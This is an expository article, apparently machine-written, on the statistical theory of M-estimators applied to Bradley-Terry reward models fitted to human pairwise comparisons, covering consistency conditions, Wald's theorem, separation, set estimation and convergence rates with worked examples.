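# When reward models learned from human comparisons converge: M-estimator theory and its conditions

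## What is an M-estimator, and in what sense is a reward model one?

An M-estimator is an estimate found by minimising an average loss over a sample. The sample mean is the simplest case, since it minimises the average squared distance to the observations. The median, least-squares regression and maximum likelihood are also M-estimators. According to the econometrics chapter *M-Estimators*, the "m" stands for "maximum likelihood-type".

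A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to a language model's response. Developers fit it by minimising an average loss over human judgments about which of two responses is better. In that sense it is an M-estimator, and a large body of statistical theory applies to it if the theory's conditions hold. The theory covers when an estimate converges as the sample grows, what it converges to and how fast. Textbook cases have a handful of parameters, whereas the reward model used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, had 6 billion (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

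### Comparison data and what a reward model is for

Each observation consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a person's choice between them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model named Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred the second answer. The triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$ represents the observation, where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ is the other response.

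Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, say that comparing is also easier than assigning calibrated scores. Developers want to use these comparisons to score responses that nobody has judged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit the reward model to the comparisons. They then use it in place of the annotators, adjusting the language model to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for straying far from the model they started with.

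For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons. The dataset covered 33,000 training prompts. For the reward model, they took a language model, removed its last layer and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and a response.

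People do not always give the same answer to the same question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use stored information about users, ten participants judged some pairs a second time after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Different people also disagree with each other. The InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. Statistical models therefore treat each choice as a random draw and make assumptions about its probability.

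### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formulated it again in 1952, as *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) recounts. Each object has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. For responses to a prompt, the strength is the exponential of a reward $r(x,y)$, so that

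$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $y \succ y'$ means that the annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds of that preference, so a difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

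*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from a model of how people choose. The annotator perceives each response's reward plus a random error, and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly those given by the formula above.

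The assumption restricts which preferences the model can represent. Suppose a person prefers A to B with odds of 3 to 1, and B to C with odds of 3 to 1. Reward differences add, so odds multiply, and the model requires odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 0.9. Real annotators may choose A over C at a different rate.

Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood. Each triple contributes a loss of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward function implies for the annotator's choice. A choice with an implied probability of 0.75 has a loss of 0.29, and one with 0.25 has a loss of 1.39. Liu and colleagues note that when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, the problem becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

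### Sample criterion and population criterion

With $n$ comparisons, the sample criterion is the average loss over them, as a function of the reward:

$$L_n(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

The M-estimator $\hat r_n$ is a minimiser of $L_n$ over the reward functions that the developer allows. In practice $r$ depends on parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and the minimisation is over those parameters. Some texts, such as van der Vaart's *M–and Z-Estimators* (2012), define M-estimators as maximisers instead, which is equivalent because minimising $L_n$ is the same as maximising $-L_n$.

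The population criterion is the expected loss on a fresh comparison,

$$L(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

The expectation averages over which prompts come up, which pairs the annotators receive, and how they answer. Pukdee and colleagues define a comparison distribution, which is how often each pair appears for a given prompt, regardless of which response wins. A pair that never appears has no weight in $L$, even if it matters later.

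We can't compute $L$ because it depends on the unknown process behind the choices. But for any fixed $r$, the law of large numbers implies that $L_n(r)$ gets close to $L(r)$ as independent comparisons accumulate. Course notes from the University of Washington conclude that the optimum of the population criterion is a reasonable target for the optimum of the sample criterion. Proving convergence requires further conditions, because the law of large numbers applies to one reward function at a time, while the position of a minimum depends on all of them at once.

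### One pair, compared many times

The smallest example has one prompt and two responses, A and B. Annotators compare them $n$ times independently, choosing A each time with probability 0.75. Real datasets seldom repeat a pair. MultiPref is one of the few that keep several people's labels for the same pair, and according to *Whose Gold?* (2026) it has only four judgments on each of its 10,461 comparisons. A reward model has to pool information across different pairs, a difficulty this example leaves out.

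Let $\delta = r(A) - r(B)$, and suppose A wins $k$ of the $n$ comparisons. The sample criterion is

$$L_n(\delta) = -\frac{k}{n}\log\sigma(\delta) - \Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\log\sigma(-\delta).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(\delta) - k/n$. The minimum therefore lies where the model's probability equals the observed share of wins, which gives $\hat\delta_n = \ln\frac{k}{n-k}$. In the population criterion, 0.75 takes the place of $k/n$, and the minimum lies at

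$$\delta^* = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10.$$

The expected loss at that point is 0.562, compared with 0.693 when the two rewards are equal. No reward function can go below 0.562, because the annotators' choices are random and some go against the favourite.

With 100 comparisons, the estimate is 0.90 if A wins 71 times and 1.32 if A wins 79 times, and neither result would be unusual. With 10,000 comparisons, equally ordinary results give 1.08 and 1.12. Convergence in probability is the precise form of this narrowing. It requires that, for any positive tolerance, however small, the probability that the estimate misses $\ln 3$ by more than the tolerance goes to zero as $n$ grows. For a tolerance of 0.25, that probability is about 30% at $n = 100$ and roughly 0.1% at $n = 1{,}000$.

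The definition allows bad runs, where the estimate ends up far off, at every sample size, as long as they become rare as the sample grows. It also allows an extra comparison to make the estimate worse. In the worst runs A wins every time, so the formula divides by zero and no finite reward difference minimises the loss. At $n = 20$ this happens about three times in a thousand.

An estimator is consistent when its distance from its target goes to zero in probability. The rate of convergence is the power of $n$ at which the distance shrinks. In this example the typical error is about $2.31/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.23 at 100 comparisons and 0.023 at 10,000. The rate is therefore $n^{-1/2}$, so reducing the error by a factor of ten requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

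### Shifts, and why the target is a set

The example uses the single number $\delta$ because comparisons cannot fix the two rewards separately. Rewards of 1.10 and 0 imply the same choices as rewards of 101.10 and 100. The same holds in general. Take any function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone and let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y^+) - r'(x,y^-) = r(x,y^+) + f(x) - r(x,y^-) - f(x) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

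Both responses answer the same prompt, so $f(x)$ cancels in every comparison. Therefore $L_n(r') = L_n(r)$ for every sample, and $L(r') = L(r)$ for the population. Rescaling the rewards, however, can change the loss. In the example, doubling both rewards would change a probability of 0.75 to 0.9 and increase the loss.

The minimiser set contains every reward that minimises the population criterion. For A and B, it is the straight line of reward pairs whose difference is $\ln 3$. With a thousand prompts there are at least a thousand free shifts, because adding a constant to all the rewards for any one prompt leaves the criterion unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and observe that guarantees about the estimate usually need an extra constraint to pick one reward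 from each set of equivalent rewards.

Such a constraint is called a normalisation. Zeng and colleagues fix the reward of one reference response, after which the likelihood has a unique maximiser. One could also require the rewards for each prompt to average zero. Ouyang and colleagues added a single constant to their reward model so that responses written by their contractors scored zero on average. That removes one overall shift but not the separate shifts for individual prompts. Some models cannot represent these shifts at all, such as a linear reward whose features contain nothing that depends on the prompt alone. Even then, as Liu and colleagues explain, the data identify only those directions of the weights that change some reward difference.

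Without a normalisation, consistency has to mean that the distance from $\hat r_n$ to the nearest minimiser goes to zero. This can happen even if the estimate itself keeps moving along the line of minimisers and never converges.

This ambiguity in the reward is usually harmless when training a language model. Rafailov and colleagues show that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal model when the training objective is reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The ambiguity does matter if a developer discards every response that scores below a fixed threshold, because a shift in the scores for one prompt would change which of its responses are kept. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. The ambiguity in a data source is harmless for an application if any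 two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result in the application.

### Convergence, the limit, and the reward one wanted

A consistent estimator can still converge to the wrong reward. Whether the estimate converges, what it converges to, and whether that limit is the reward people wanted are separate questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

Convergence concerns only the relation between $L_n$ and $L$. The main theorem in the University of Washington notes does not assume that the model is correct. Under its conditions, the estimate approaches the optimum of the population criterion even when no parameter value could have generated the data. So if a reward model barely changes as comparisons accumulate, that is not evidence that people choose the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

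Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model describes the choices, every minimiser of the population criterion reproduces the true choice probabilities on the pairs that annotators compare. If people choose in some other way, the limit is only the best fit available. Even a correct probability can describe different populations. In the example, every annotator might waver and pick A three times in four, or three quarters of annotators might always pick A and the rest always pick B. If each comparison goes to a fresh annotator, drawn at random, both populations generate data with the same distribution, and the estimate converges to $\ln 3$ in both. That number measures how strongly each person leans towards A in the first population and the size of the majority in the second.

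We cannot tell these apart by collecting more data. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) isolates this kind of problem by assuming an infinite, exhaustive set of preferences. It calls a model of human choice identifiable if such a dataset would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Identifiability in this sense is a property of how people choose, so a better learning algorithm cannot make up for its absence.

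A reward model can converge without capturing what the developer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not "human values" in any broader sense. Suppose answer A is wrong but fluent, answer B is right but clumsy, and annotators pick A three times in four because they do not check. After a million comparisons, the estimated reward difference between A and B would typically be within about 0.002 of $\ln 3$, and the reward model would still score the wrong answer higher.

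## When does an M-estimator converge to the minimisers of the population criterion?

The sample criterion can converge to the population criterion at every fixed parameter value while its minimiser converges to the wrong value. Suppose the parameter $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and the population criterion is $L(\theta) = \theta$, which is minimised at 0. Let the sample criterion $L_n(\theta)$ also equal $\theta$, except for a dip to $-1$ of width $1/n^2$ centred at $1 - 1/n$. The dip eventually moves past any fixed $\theta$, so $L_n(\theta)$ converges to $L(\theta)$ everywhere. But the minimiser of $L_n$ is $1 - 1/n$, which converges to 1, where $L$ is largest. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, gives a similar example and verifies it in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. His functions converge to 0 at each fixed parameter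 value, but the $n$th function equals 1 at a value that changes with $n$.

Suppose that no pair ever appears twice, that annotators choose the favourite in each pair with probability 0.75, and that the reward model is a lookup table that can give each pair any reward difference. The model can then score the winner of every observed comparison far above the loser, which brings $L_n$ close to 0 at every sample size, even though the population criterion never goes below 0.562. The law of large numbers guarantees that $L_n$ converges to the population criterion for any reward function chosen in advance, but this guarantee doesn't cover the function the developer chooses after seeing the data.

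### The basic theorem

To rule this out, we need to control the two criteria at all parameter values together. Let

$$\Delta_n = \sup_{\theta}\,|L_n(\theta) - L(\theta)|$$

be the largest gap between them anywhere in the parameter space. Convergence is uniform if $\Delta_n$ goes to zero in probability. The population criterion has a well-separated minimum at $\theta_0$ if, for every distance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is some $\eta > 0$ such that $L(\theta) \ge L(\theta_0) + \eta$ for all $\theta$ at distance $\varepsilon$ or more from $\theta_0$. (This has nothing to do with separation in a sample, which comes up below.) The estimate only has to minimise the sample criterion approximately:

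$$L_n(\hat\theta_n) \le L_n(\theta_0) + e_n,$$

where the optimisation error $e_n \ge 0$ goes to zero in probability. Under these conditions $\hat\theta_n$ converges to $\theta_0$ in probability.

The proof, which Bachoc (2024), in *Asymptotic statistics*, gives for maximisers, takes one line of inequalities. Moving from $L$ to $L_n$ costs at most $\Delta_n$, and so does moving back:

$$L(\hat\theta_n) \le L_n(\hat\theta_n) + \Delta_n \le L_n(\theta_0) + e_n + \Delta_n \le L(\theta_0) + e_n + 2\Delta_n.$$

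If $\hat\theta_n$ is at least $\varepsilon$ away from $\theta_0$, then $L(\hat\theta_n) \ge L(\theta_0) + \eta$, so $e_n + 2\Delta_n \ge \eta$. Since $e_n$ and $\Delta_n$ both go to zero in probability, the probability that $\hat\theta_n$ is this far from $\theta_0$ also goes to zero. The same argument works when many parameters minimise $L$, provided that $L$ exceeds its minimum by at least $\eta$ everywhere outside an $\varepsilon$-neighbourhood of the minimiser set.

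The allowance for $e_n$ is useful because numerical optimisers rarely reach an exact minimum. It also covers penalties that discourage extreme parameters. If a developer minimises $L_n(\theta) + \lambda_n \|\theta\|^2$, the result minimises $L_n$ up to an error of at most $\lambda_n \|\theta_0\|^2$, so the estimator is still consistent as long as $\lambda_n$ goes to zero. An error that stays constant can prevent consistency. In the earlier example of two responses, where A wins with probability 0.75, an optimiser that stops whenever the loss is within 0.01 of its minimum can miss the true reward difference of $\ln 3$ by about a third, however many comparisons there are.

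Requiring the minimum to be well separated is stronger than requiring it to be unique. The function $\theta^2/(1+\theta^4)$ has its only minimum at 0, where it equals 0, but it also falls back towards 0 as $\theta$ grows, so an approximate minimiser could diverge to infinity. Coretto had to make this distinction when he wrote the theorem in Lean, because uniqueness alone was not enough for the proof.

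If the criterion is continuous and the parameter space is compact, which in finitely many dimensions means closed and bounded, a unique minimiser $\theta_0$ is always well separated. The lecture notes *Limiting distribution of M-estimators* prove this by contradiction. If the minimum were not well separated, the criterion would approach its minimum along some sequence of points that are all at least $\varepsilon$ away from $\theta_0$. By compactness, a subsequence would converge, and by continuity its limit would be a second minimiser, contradicting uniqueness.

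Compactness also helps to prove uniform convergence. Bachoc does this for a compact parameter space, assuming that the loss is continuous in the parameter and that the largest absolute loss over all parameters has a finite expectation. Around each parameter value he takes a ball so small that the highest and lowest loss within it differ by little on average. Because the space is compact, finitely many of these balls cover it, so by the law of large numbers the sample averages of the highest and lowest loss converge in all of them at the same time. The average loss at any parameter lies between the two averages for a ball that contains it.

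For the two responses we can calculate the gap exactly. If A wins $k$ of $n$ comparisons,

$$L_n(\delta) - L(\delta) = \Big(0.75 - \frac{k}{n}\Big)\,\delta.$$

If we only allow reward differences between $-B$ and $B$, the largest gap is $B\,|k/n - 0.75|$, which goes to zero. Over the whole real line, the largest gap is infinite unless $k/n$ equals 0.75, so uniform convergence fails even in this very simple reward-learning problem. The estimate is still consistent, so the conditions of the basic theorem are sufficient but not necessary.

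### Wald's theorem

Abraham Wald published a different consistency proof in 1949. It needs only a one-sided bound, because the only real danger is that $L_n$ becomes too low somewhere far from the minimisers. It does no harm if $L_n$ is too high there. The modern version is Theorem 5.14 in van der Vaart's textbook, which Reverbel and Segers (2026), in *Unrestricted conditional maximum likelihood estimation for a Fréchet regression model*, restate and extend. Turned round for minimisation, it assumes independent observations from one distribution and the following conditions:

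- For almost every observation, the loss is lower semicontinuous in $\theta$, meaning that it can jump down at a point but not up: its value there is no higher than the limit of its values along any sequence approaching the point.
- Each $\theta$ has a small ball around it on which the lowest loss has an expectation above $-\infty$. This is the integrable local bound.
- The minimiser set $\Theta_0$ is not empty, and $L_n(\hat\theta_n) \le L_n(\theta_0) + e_n$ for some $\theta_0$ in it, with $e_n$ going to zero in probability.

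Then, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every compact set $K$,

$$P\big(d(\hat\theta_n, \Theta_0) \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ \hat\theta_n \in K\big) \to 0,$$

where $d(\hat\theta_n, \Theta_0)$ is the distance to the nearest minimiser. If the estimate lies in some fixed compact set with probability approaching one, its distance to the minimiser set therefore goes to zero. The minimiser does not have to be unique.

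The proof covers the part of $K$ at distance $\varepsilon$ or more from $\Theta_0$ with small balls, a step that *Consistency of the MLE under mixture models* (2016) sets out in detail. As a ball around a point $\theta$ in that region shrinks, the expected lowest loss in the ball rises to a limit of at least $L(\theta)$, by semicontinuity and the local bound. Since $L(\theta)$ is greater than the minimum of $L$, some ball around $\theta$ has an expected lowest loss above that minimum. Finitely many such balls cover the region. By the law of large numbers, the average of the lowest losses in each ball ends up above the minimum of $L$ by a fixed margin, and $L_n$ is at least that average everywhere in the ball. But $L_n(\hat\theta_n)$ is at most $L_n(\theta_0) + e_n$, which is bounded above by a sequence that converges to the minimum. So the probability that $\hat\theta_n$ is in the region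 goes to zero.

The loss for reward models satisfies two of these conditions. It is bounded below by zero, and it is continuous in the reward difference, so it is also continuous in the parameters of any reward model whose scores vary continuously with them. If the comparisons are independent, the only conditions left to check are that the population criterion has a minimiser and that the estimate stays within a compact set.

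### Where the conditions fail

Semicontinuity prevents estimates from converging to a point where the loss is high even though it is low nearby. Let the parameter space be the interval from 0 to 1 together with the separate point 2. Suppose that every observation gives the same loss, which is $\theta$ for $0 < \theta \le 1$, 1 at $\theta = 0$, and 0 at $\theta = 2$. The only minimiser is 2. But the estimates $\hat\theta_n = 1/n$ are approximate minimisers, since their losses go to zero, and they converge to 0.

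The local bound rules out losses that fall to $-\infty$ around particular data points. Suppose half of a population follows a standard normal distribution and the other half follows a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, which we estimate by maximum likelihood. If we set the unknown mean equal to the first observation and let the unknown standard deviation shrink to zero, the likelihood grows without limit, whatever the other observations are. This happens at every sample size, so an unrestricted search for the maximum leads to a normal component concentrated on one data point.

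A single normal distribution also has an unbounded likelihood when there is only one observation. Coretto notes that it therefore fails the usual compactness and boundedness conditions. But once the sample contains two different values, the likelihood reaches a maximum at the sample mean and the uncorrected sample variance, both of which are consistent. An estimator may therefore still converge when these conditions fail, but showing that it does requires a different proof.

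For compactness, the two responses are enough. Suppose annotators compare them five times, with A winning each time with probability 0.75. The probability that all five choices agree is

$$0.75^5 + 0.25^5 \approx 0.24.$$

If A wins all five, the sample criterion $\ln(1 + e^{-\delta})$ keeps decreasing as $\delta$ grows, so the estimate is infinite. The estimate is minus infinity if B wins all five. This is called separation, and it occurs when some reward function orders every observed comparison correctly, because multiplying its rewards by a larger number then always reduces the loss further.

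With ten comparisons, the probability of separation falls to about 6%, and it keeps falling geometrically as comparisons are added. The estimate therefore lies in a compact set with probability approaching one, and Wald's theorem gives consistency. Because the estimate is occasionally infinite, the mean error over repeated samples is infinite at every sample size, even though the estimate converges in probability.

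If everyone always prefers A, more data does not help. The population criterion is then also $\ln(1 + e^{-\delta})$, where $\delta$ is the reward difference, and it has no finite minimiser for an estimate to converge to. In practice the developer still gets a finite estimate, but the optimiser's stopping rule or the penalty determines its value. Adding $0.01\,\delta^2$ to the loss gives a reward difference of 2.8, while adding $0.001\,\delta^2$ gives 4.7. The implied probabilities that A wins, 0.94 and 0.99, differ far less than the rewards do.

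### Bounds and points at infinity

One solution is to assume that the parameters lie in a compact set. Bücher, Segers and Staud (2025), in *Consistency of M-estimators for non-identically distributed data*, call compactness vital for their proofs, though they add that suitable adjustments extend the results to other spaces. Reverbel and Segers find the assumption unsatisfactory, because one can't verify it from the data and the bounds may be arbitrary. With the two responses, for example, if the developer only allows reward differences between $-1$ and 1, the population criterion on that interval is smallest at 1. The estimate therefore converges to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73 rather than 0.75.

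Reverbel and Segers add points at infinity to the parameter space instead. For the two responses, we can add $+\infty$ and $-\infty$ to the real line and measure the distance between two reward differences by the difference in the probabilities they imply, which makes the extended line compact. At $+\infty$ the loss is 0 when A wins and infinite when B wins, so as long as B sometimes wins, the expected loss there is infinite and $+\infty$ is not a minimiser. Wald's theorem then applies to the whole extended line, and the estimate converges to $\ln 3$ without any assumed bound. When everyone prefers A, $+\infty$ is the unique minimiser, and the estimate equals it from the first comparison onwards.

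With several parameters, an estimate can diverge in many directions. Reverbel and Segers study a regression model for heavy-tailed outcomes and give each direction of the regression coefficients its own point at infinity. They tried several ways of adding such points, and none worked with Wald's original theorem. Their extension of the theorem groups observations into blocks and applies the conditions to each block's average. With $p$ regression coefficients, blocks of at least $p+1$ observations suffice. Comparisons raise a similar difficulty, because a single comparison only constrains the parameters along the difference between the two responses' features. The loss from that comparison stays the same however far the estimate moves in a direction that leaves the reward difference unchanged.

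### Convexity in place of compactness

This machinery is unnecessary when the criterion is convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never lies below the graph. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the reward difference, so it is also convex in the weights of a linear reward model.

Suppose $L$ has a unique minimiser $\theta_0$. The sphere of radius $\varepsilon$ around $\theta_0$ is compact, so $L$ is at least $L(\theta_0) + \eta$ on it for some $\eta > 0$. For convex functions, convergence at each point implies uniform convergence on compact sets. So with probability approaching one, $L_n$ exceeds $L_n(\theta_0)$ by at least $\eta/2$ everywhere on the sphere.

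Now take any $\theta$ outside the sphere. The segment from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$ crosses the sphere at some point $\theta_s = (1-t)\theta_0 + t\theta$ with $0 < t < 1$, and convexity gives

$$L_n(\theta_s) \le (1-t)\,L_n(\theta_0) + t\,L_n(\theta).$$

Rearranging,

$$L_n(\theta) \ge L_n(\theta_0) + \frac{L_n(\theta_s) - L_n(\theta_0)}{t} > L_n(\theta_0) + \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

No point outside the sphere can therefore minimise $L_n$, even approximately. The argument also proves that a minimiser exists, since $L_n$ is continuous and must attain a smallest value inside the sphere. It does not require comparing $L_n$ with $L$ far outside the sphere. *Asymptotic theory for maximum likelihood estimates in reduced-rank multivariate generalised linear models* (2017) uses this reasoning for maximisation. For a strictly concave criterion, its Proposition 6.1 requires an integrable bound only on each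 compact set and establishes existence, uniqueness and consistency.

In one dimension the proof is even shorter. Bachoc shows that if the derivative of the sample criterion never decreases, convergence of the derivative at each fixed parameter value is enough, provided that the limiting derivative changes sign at the target. For the two responses, the derivative $\sigma(\delta) - k/n$ increases with $\delta$, so the estimate is within 0.5 of $\ln 3$ exactly when the derivative is negative at $\ln 3 - 0.5$ and positive at $\ln 3 + 0.5$. This happens when A's share of the wins, $k/n$, is between 0.645 and 0.832. By the ordinary law of large numbers, the probability of this approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

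The convexity argument still requires the population criterion to have a finite minimiser, so it doesn't cover the unanimous case. In larger problems, whether a finite minimiser exists depends on which responses annotators compare with each other, as a later section explains. A neural network's loss is still convex in its scores but generally not in its weights, so the argument generally doesn't apply to neural networks.

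### One minimiser or the whole set

We can add a third response, C, that annotators never see. We fix B's reward at 0 and restrict the other two rewards to between $-5$ and 5. The population criterion then depends only on A's reward, so its minimisers are all the pairs with $r(A) = \ln 3$ and $r(C)$ anywhere between $-5$ and 5. Wald's theorem guarantees that an M-estimator approaches this set, but the estimator gives C a single reward, say 2, without indicating that $-4$ would fit the data equally well.

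Redner showed in 1981 that maximum likelihood estimates approach the minimiser set when it contains several points. Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer (2006), in *Estimation and Confidence Regions for Parameter Sets in Econometric Models*, cite this result and point out that it doesn't make the estimate consistent for the set itself. They measure success by the Hausdorff distance between two sets,

$$d_H(A,B) = \max\Big\{\sup_{a \in A} d(a,B),\ \sup_{b \in B} d(b,A)\Big\}.$$

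The Hausdorff distance between two sets is small only if every point of each set is close to some point of the other. An estimate with $r(A) = \ln 3$ and $r(C) = 2$ lies in the minimiser set, so its distance to the set is zero. But the set also contains a point with $r(C) = -5$, so the Hausdorff distance is 7, and more comparisons of A with B can't reduce it.

To estimate the whole set, they keep every parameter whose sample criterion is close enough to the minimum. Translated to the loss used here, the estimate is the level set

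$$\hat\Theta_n = \Big\{\theta : L_n(\theta) \le \min_{\theta'} L_n(\theta') + \frac{c_n}{a_n}\Big\}.$$

The rate $a_n$ reflects how quickly the sample criterion $L_n$ flattens out over the true minimiser set $\Theta_0$. It must be such that $a_n$ times the largest excess of $L_n$ over its minimum, taken across $\Theta_0$, stays bounded in probability. In regular problems $a_n = n$. The slack $c_n$ must grow without limit, but slowly enough that $c_n/a_n$ goes to zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest $c_n = \ln n$.

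Their consistency theorem assumes a compact parameter space, a continuous population criterion and uniform convergence. The level set consists of the parameters whose sample criterion is within $c_n/a_n$ of its minimum. It eventually contains all of $\Theta_0$, because the excess of the sample criterion at the true minimisers, multiplied by $a_n$, stays bounded while $c_n$ grows without bound. Uniform convergence also puts the population criterion of every parameter in the level set close to its minimum, so these parameters must be near $\Theta_0$. The Hausdorff distance between the level set and $\Theta_0$ therefore converges to zero in probability.

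For a rate, the criterion also has to rise fast enough away from the set. Their polynomial growth condition requires constants $\kappa$, $s$ and $\gamma$, all positive, such that

$$L_n(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_n(\theta') \ge \kappa\,\big(\min\{d(\theta,\Theta_0),\,s\}\big)^{\gamma}$$

with probability close to one in large samples, for all $\theta$ outside a small neighbourhood of $\Theta_0$ that shrinks at rate $a_n^{-1/\gamma}$. A parameter in the level set has an excess of at most $c_n/a_n$. Once this falls below $\kappa s^\gamma$, the parameter's distance from $\Theta_0$ is at most of order $(c_n/a_n)^{1/\gamma}$. With quadratic growth ($\gamma = 2$), $a_n = n$ and $c_n = \ln n$, the Hausdorff distance shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$. Quadratic growth is the sample version of the curvature condition that the next section uses for a single minimiser.

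For A, B and C, the level set at 1,000 comparisons contains every pair of values with $r(A)$ within about 0.27 of the estimate and $r(C)$ between $-5$ and 5. At 10,000 comparisons, the range for $r(A)$ narrows to within about 0.10 of the estimate, while the range for $r(C)$ stays the same. From the level set, a developer would learn that the data contain no information about C, which a single fitted reward model would not reveal.

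The growing slack slows convergence by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$, about 3 at 10,000 comparisons. Chernozhukov and colleagues show with a small example why a fixed level can fail. The true set is the interval from 0 to 2. The sample criterion is exactly 0 between 1 and 2, but between 0 and 1 it equals a chi-square random variable divided by $n$. If $c$ is the 95th percentile of that variable, then at every sample size there is a 5% chance that the level set omits the left half of the interval, which makes its Hausdorff distance from the true set 1.

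A fixed level can still give a confidence region. If $c$ is the 95th percentile of the largest scaled excess over $\Theta_0$, the level set contains all of $\Theta_0$ with probability 95%. This percentile can be estimated by recomputing the criterion on many smaller subsamples. In simulations with samples of 1,000 and 2,000, subsamples of 300 to 400 and one or two rounds of the procedure gave good results.

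Some problems need no slack. Suppose graders report ranges, such as "between 6 and 8 out of 10", and we want the average of the exact scores they had in mind. Any value between the average lower end and the average upper end is possible. The criterion is zero inside that interval and rises quadratically outside it. Its sample version is zero between the two sample averages, so the level set with $c = 0$ is the interval between them, and it converges at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ without the logarithm. This works because the sample criterion is exactly zero on the true interval, except for at most a thin strip at each end.

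Neural networks may need more slack than $\ln n$. According to Chernozhukov and colleagues, Fukumizu (2003) found that the likelihood ratio, which is proportional to $n$ times the excess in the sample criterion, can be unusually large for multi-layer networks. In that case $a_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, and a level set with slack $\ln n / n$ could miss part of the minimiser set.

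## What determines how fast an M-estimator converges?

How fast an M-estimator converges depends on how steeply the population criterion rises away from its minimum and how much the sample criterion fluctuates near that minimum. A steep rise keeps the estimate close to its target, and large fluctuations can move it further away.

We can calculate both for the two responses A and B, where annotators choose A with probability 0.75 and the target is $\delta^* = \ln 3$. Near $\delta^*$, the population criterion rises quadratically:

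$$L(\delta) - L(\delta^*) \approx 0.094\,(\delta-\delta^*)^2,$$

where 0.094 is half of $0.75 \times 0.25$. If A wins $k$ of $n$ comparisons, the gap $L_n - L$ changes by $(0.75 - k/n)(\delta - \delta^*)$ between $\delta^*$ and $\delta$. This is typically about $0.43\,|\delta-\delta^*|/\sqrt n$ in size. The sample criterion can only be lower at $\delta$ than at $\delta^*$ if this fluctuation outweighs the rise. The two are equal at a distance of about $4.6/\sqrt n$. Several times further out, the quadratic rise almost always wins, so the error is of order $n^{-1/2}$. The typical error of $2.31/\sqrt n$ is half the crossing distance, because a parabola has its minimum halfway between the two points where it crosses zero.

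### The rate theorem

The general result is Theorem 3.2.5 in van der Vaart and Wellner's 1996 book on empirical processes, in the chapter *M-Estimators*. *An Introduction to Permutation Processes (version 0.5)* (2024) gives a modern version for maximisers. For minimisers, with $d$ as the distance between parameters, the conditions are:

- The curvature condition holds near the target: for some $c > 0$, $L(\theta) - L(\theta_0) \ge c\,d(\theta,\theta_0)^2$.
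- The local fluctuation is under control: for all small $\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{d(\theta,\theta_0)\le\delta}\big|(L_n-L)(\theta)-(L_n-L)(\theta_0)\big| \le \frac{\phi(\delta)}{\sqrt n}.$$

- The function $\phi$ grows more slowly than a square, in the sense that $\phi(\delta)/\delta^{\alpha}$ is decreasing for some $\alpha < 2$.
- The estimate is consistent, and its sample criterion exceeds the minimum by at most order $\delta_n^2$.

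Here $\delta_n$ is any sequence going to zero that satisfies $\phi(\delta_n) \le \sqrt n\,\delta_n^2$. The theorem's conclusion is that $d(\hat\theta_n,\theta_0)$ is of order $\delta_n$ in probability. That means that for any probability short of one, such as 99%, some fixed multiple of $\delta_n$ exceeds the error with at least that probability in all large samples. To get the best rate the theorem can give, we solve

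$$\phi(\delta) = \sqrt n\,\delta^2.$$

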